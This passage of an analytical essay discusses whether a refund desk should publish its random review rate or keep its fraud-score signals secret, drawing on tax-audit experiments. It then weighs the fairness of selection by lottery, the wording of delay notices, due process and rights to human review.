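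Later work supports disclosure. In *Getting the word out* (2009), Alm, Jackson and McKee conclude from experiments that a tax authority does best to announce its audit rates credibly in advance and emphasise how often it audited people in the previous period. The evidence on publicising past audits is less clear. In their 2004 paper, *Audit Information Dissemination, Taxpayer Communication, and Compliance*, every participant knew the audit rate, and official counts of the last round's audits may not have improved compliance. Compliance rose when participants could send one another messages about their audits, even though the messages didn't have to be true.

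A published rate also changes what people learn from a review. Kasper (2022), in *Tax compliance after an audit*, explains that being audited should raise a taxpayer's estimate of the audit rate only if they don't already know it. Likewise, a claimant who knows and believes the desk's published rate has no reason to think review is less likely after a run of unreviewed claims.

The refund desk should therefore publish its rate if the rate is high enough to deter fraud and the desk can show that it actually reviews claims at that rate. If it can review only 5% of claims at random, it would do better to say that it reviews some at random and leave out the number. This will deter people who overestimate the rate, but not a fraudster who can measure it with a script.

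### What to keep secret

Publishing the review rate is very different from announcing who will be reviewed. In *Audit Certainty, Audit Productivity, and Taxpayer Compliance*, Alm and McKee told some participants in advance that they would be audited. Those participants complied more, but the others worked out that they would not be audited and complied less, and overall compliance fell.

The signs of fraud behind the risk score should usually stay secret too. At the earlier review rates of 40% for high-scoring claims and 1.1% for the rest, a fraudster loses an average of $220 on a false $100 claim in the first group and gains $91 in the second. Publishing the signs would show fraudsters how to move from the first group to the second. *Accountable Algorithms* gives the same reason for tax authorities to conceal which details on a return they associate with evasion.

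Some rules still work when everyone knows them. If the desk reviews claims of every size often enough to make fraud unprofitable, a fraudster gains nothing by knowing the rates. Publishing a rule is also fairly safe when it depends on something that is hard to change. *Accountable Algorithms* contrasts annual income, which is hard to alter for one loan application, with weaker indicators that people can easily manipulate.

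A desk with weak reviewers also has a reason not to publish their catch rate. In *Audits as Signals*, Kotowski and co-authors model people who don't know how good an auditor is at finding false reports. A weak auditor can then get some compliance by imitating a strong one, but it loses this advantage once people learn how much it misses. The desk still has to measure the catch rate for its own use.

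### Is selection by lot fair?

The main argument for a lottery is that it gives everyone the same chance of a review. A score that depends on something stable, such as a postcode, may select the same honest customer every time. Under a uniform 5% lottery, a customer who makes ten claims has a 60% chance of never facing a review and only about a 1% chance of facing three or more. The philosopher John Broome argued that when people have equal claims to something that can't be shared, a lottery is fairer than simply choosing among them. The same reasoning can apply to a burden that only some people must bear.

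Critics can answer that the burden falls mostly on innocent people. If one claim in 100 is false, about 495 of the desk's 500 randomly chosen reviews each day will delay an honest customer. Two people with identical claims might also get their refunds at different times, one in two seconds and the other in two days. Both had the same chance of being reviewed, but that may be little comfort to someone who needed the money.

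A fixed threshold doesn't treat like cases alike either, since it separates people whose scores differ by a single point. But the difference in scores is at least a reason for treating them differently, whereas in a lottery the only reason is the draw. It also seems wrong to ignore strong evidence that one claim is honest and another is false. The best answer is to let the review probability rise with the score, although this brings back some of the profiling that the lottery was meant to avoid. At review rates of 40% and 1.1%, high-scoring customers are 36 times as likely to be reviewed as low-scoring ones. If the score is biased against a group, the lottery will be too, although no individual member is certain to be picked.

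Reducing the burden of review may do more for fairness than adjusting the odds of selection. If the desk paid first and reviewed later, honest customers wouldn't have to wait. It could instead give them a $5 credit for the delay, but that would cost about $2,475 a day, nearly as much as the 500 reviews.

The desk can avoid revealing which claims the score flagged by giving everyone whose claim is delayed the same notice, explaining that it chooses some claims by chance and others because of their details. If it instead reassured customers chosen by chance that nobody suspects them, anyone whose claim was delayed without that message would know that the score had flagged it, which is what a prober wants to learn.

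The law can limit how an organisation uses a lottery. *Accountable Algorithms* notes that American due process requires the government to apply general rules instead of designing them for particular people. A tax agency that gave extra weight to one postcode, gender and birth month could end up targeting a single person. Fixing the lottery's rules in advance and letting others check the draw makes such targeting easier to rule out. The due process requirement doesn't bind a private retailer.

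Random review also can't replace a right to human review. European data protection law, for example, lets people ask for human intervention in some significant automated decisions. Where such a right applies, the organisation has to provide a person to everyone who asks, whether or not their case was randomly selected. Those requests take up reviewers' time, so the organisation must allow for them before deciding how many random reviews its reviewers have time for.
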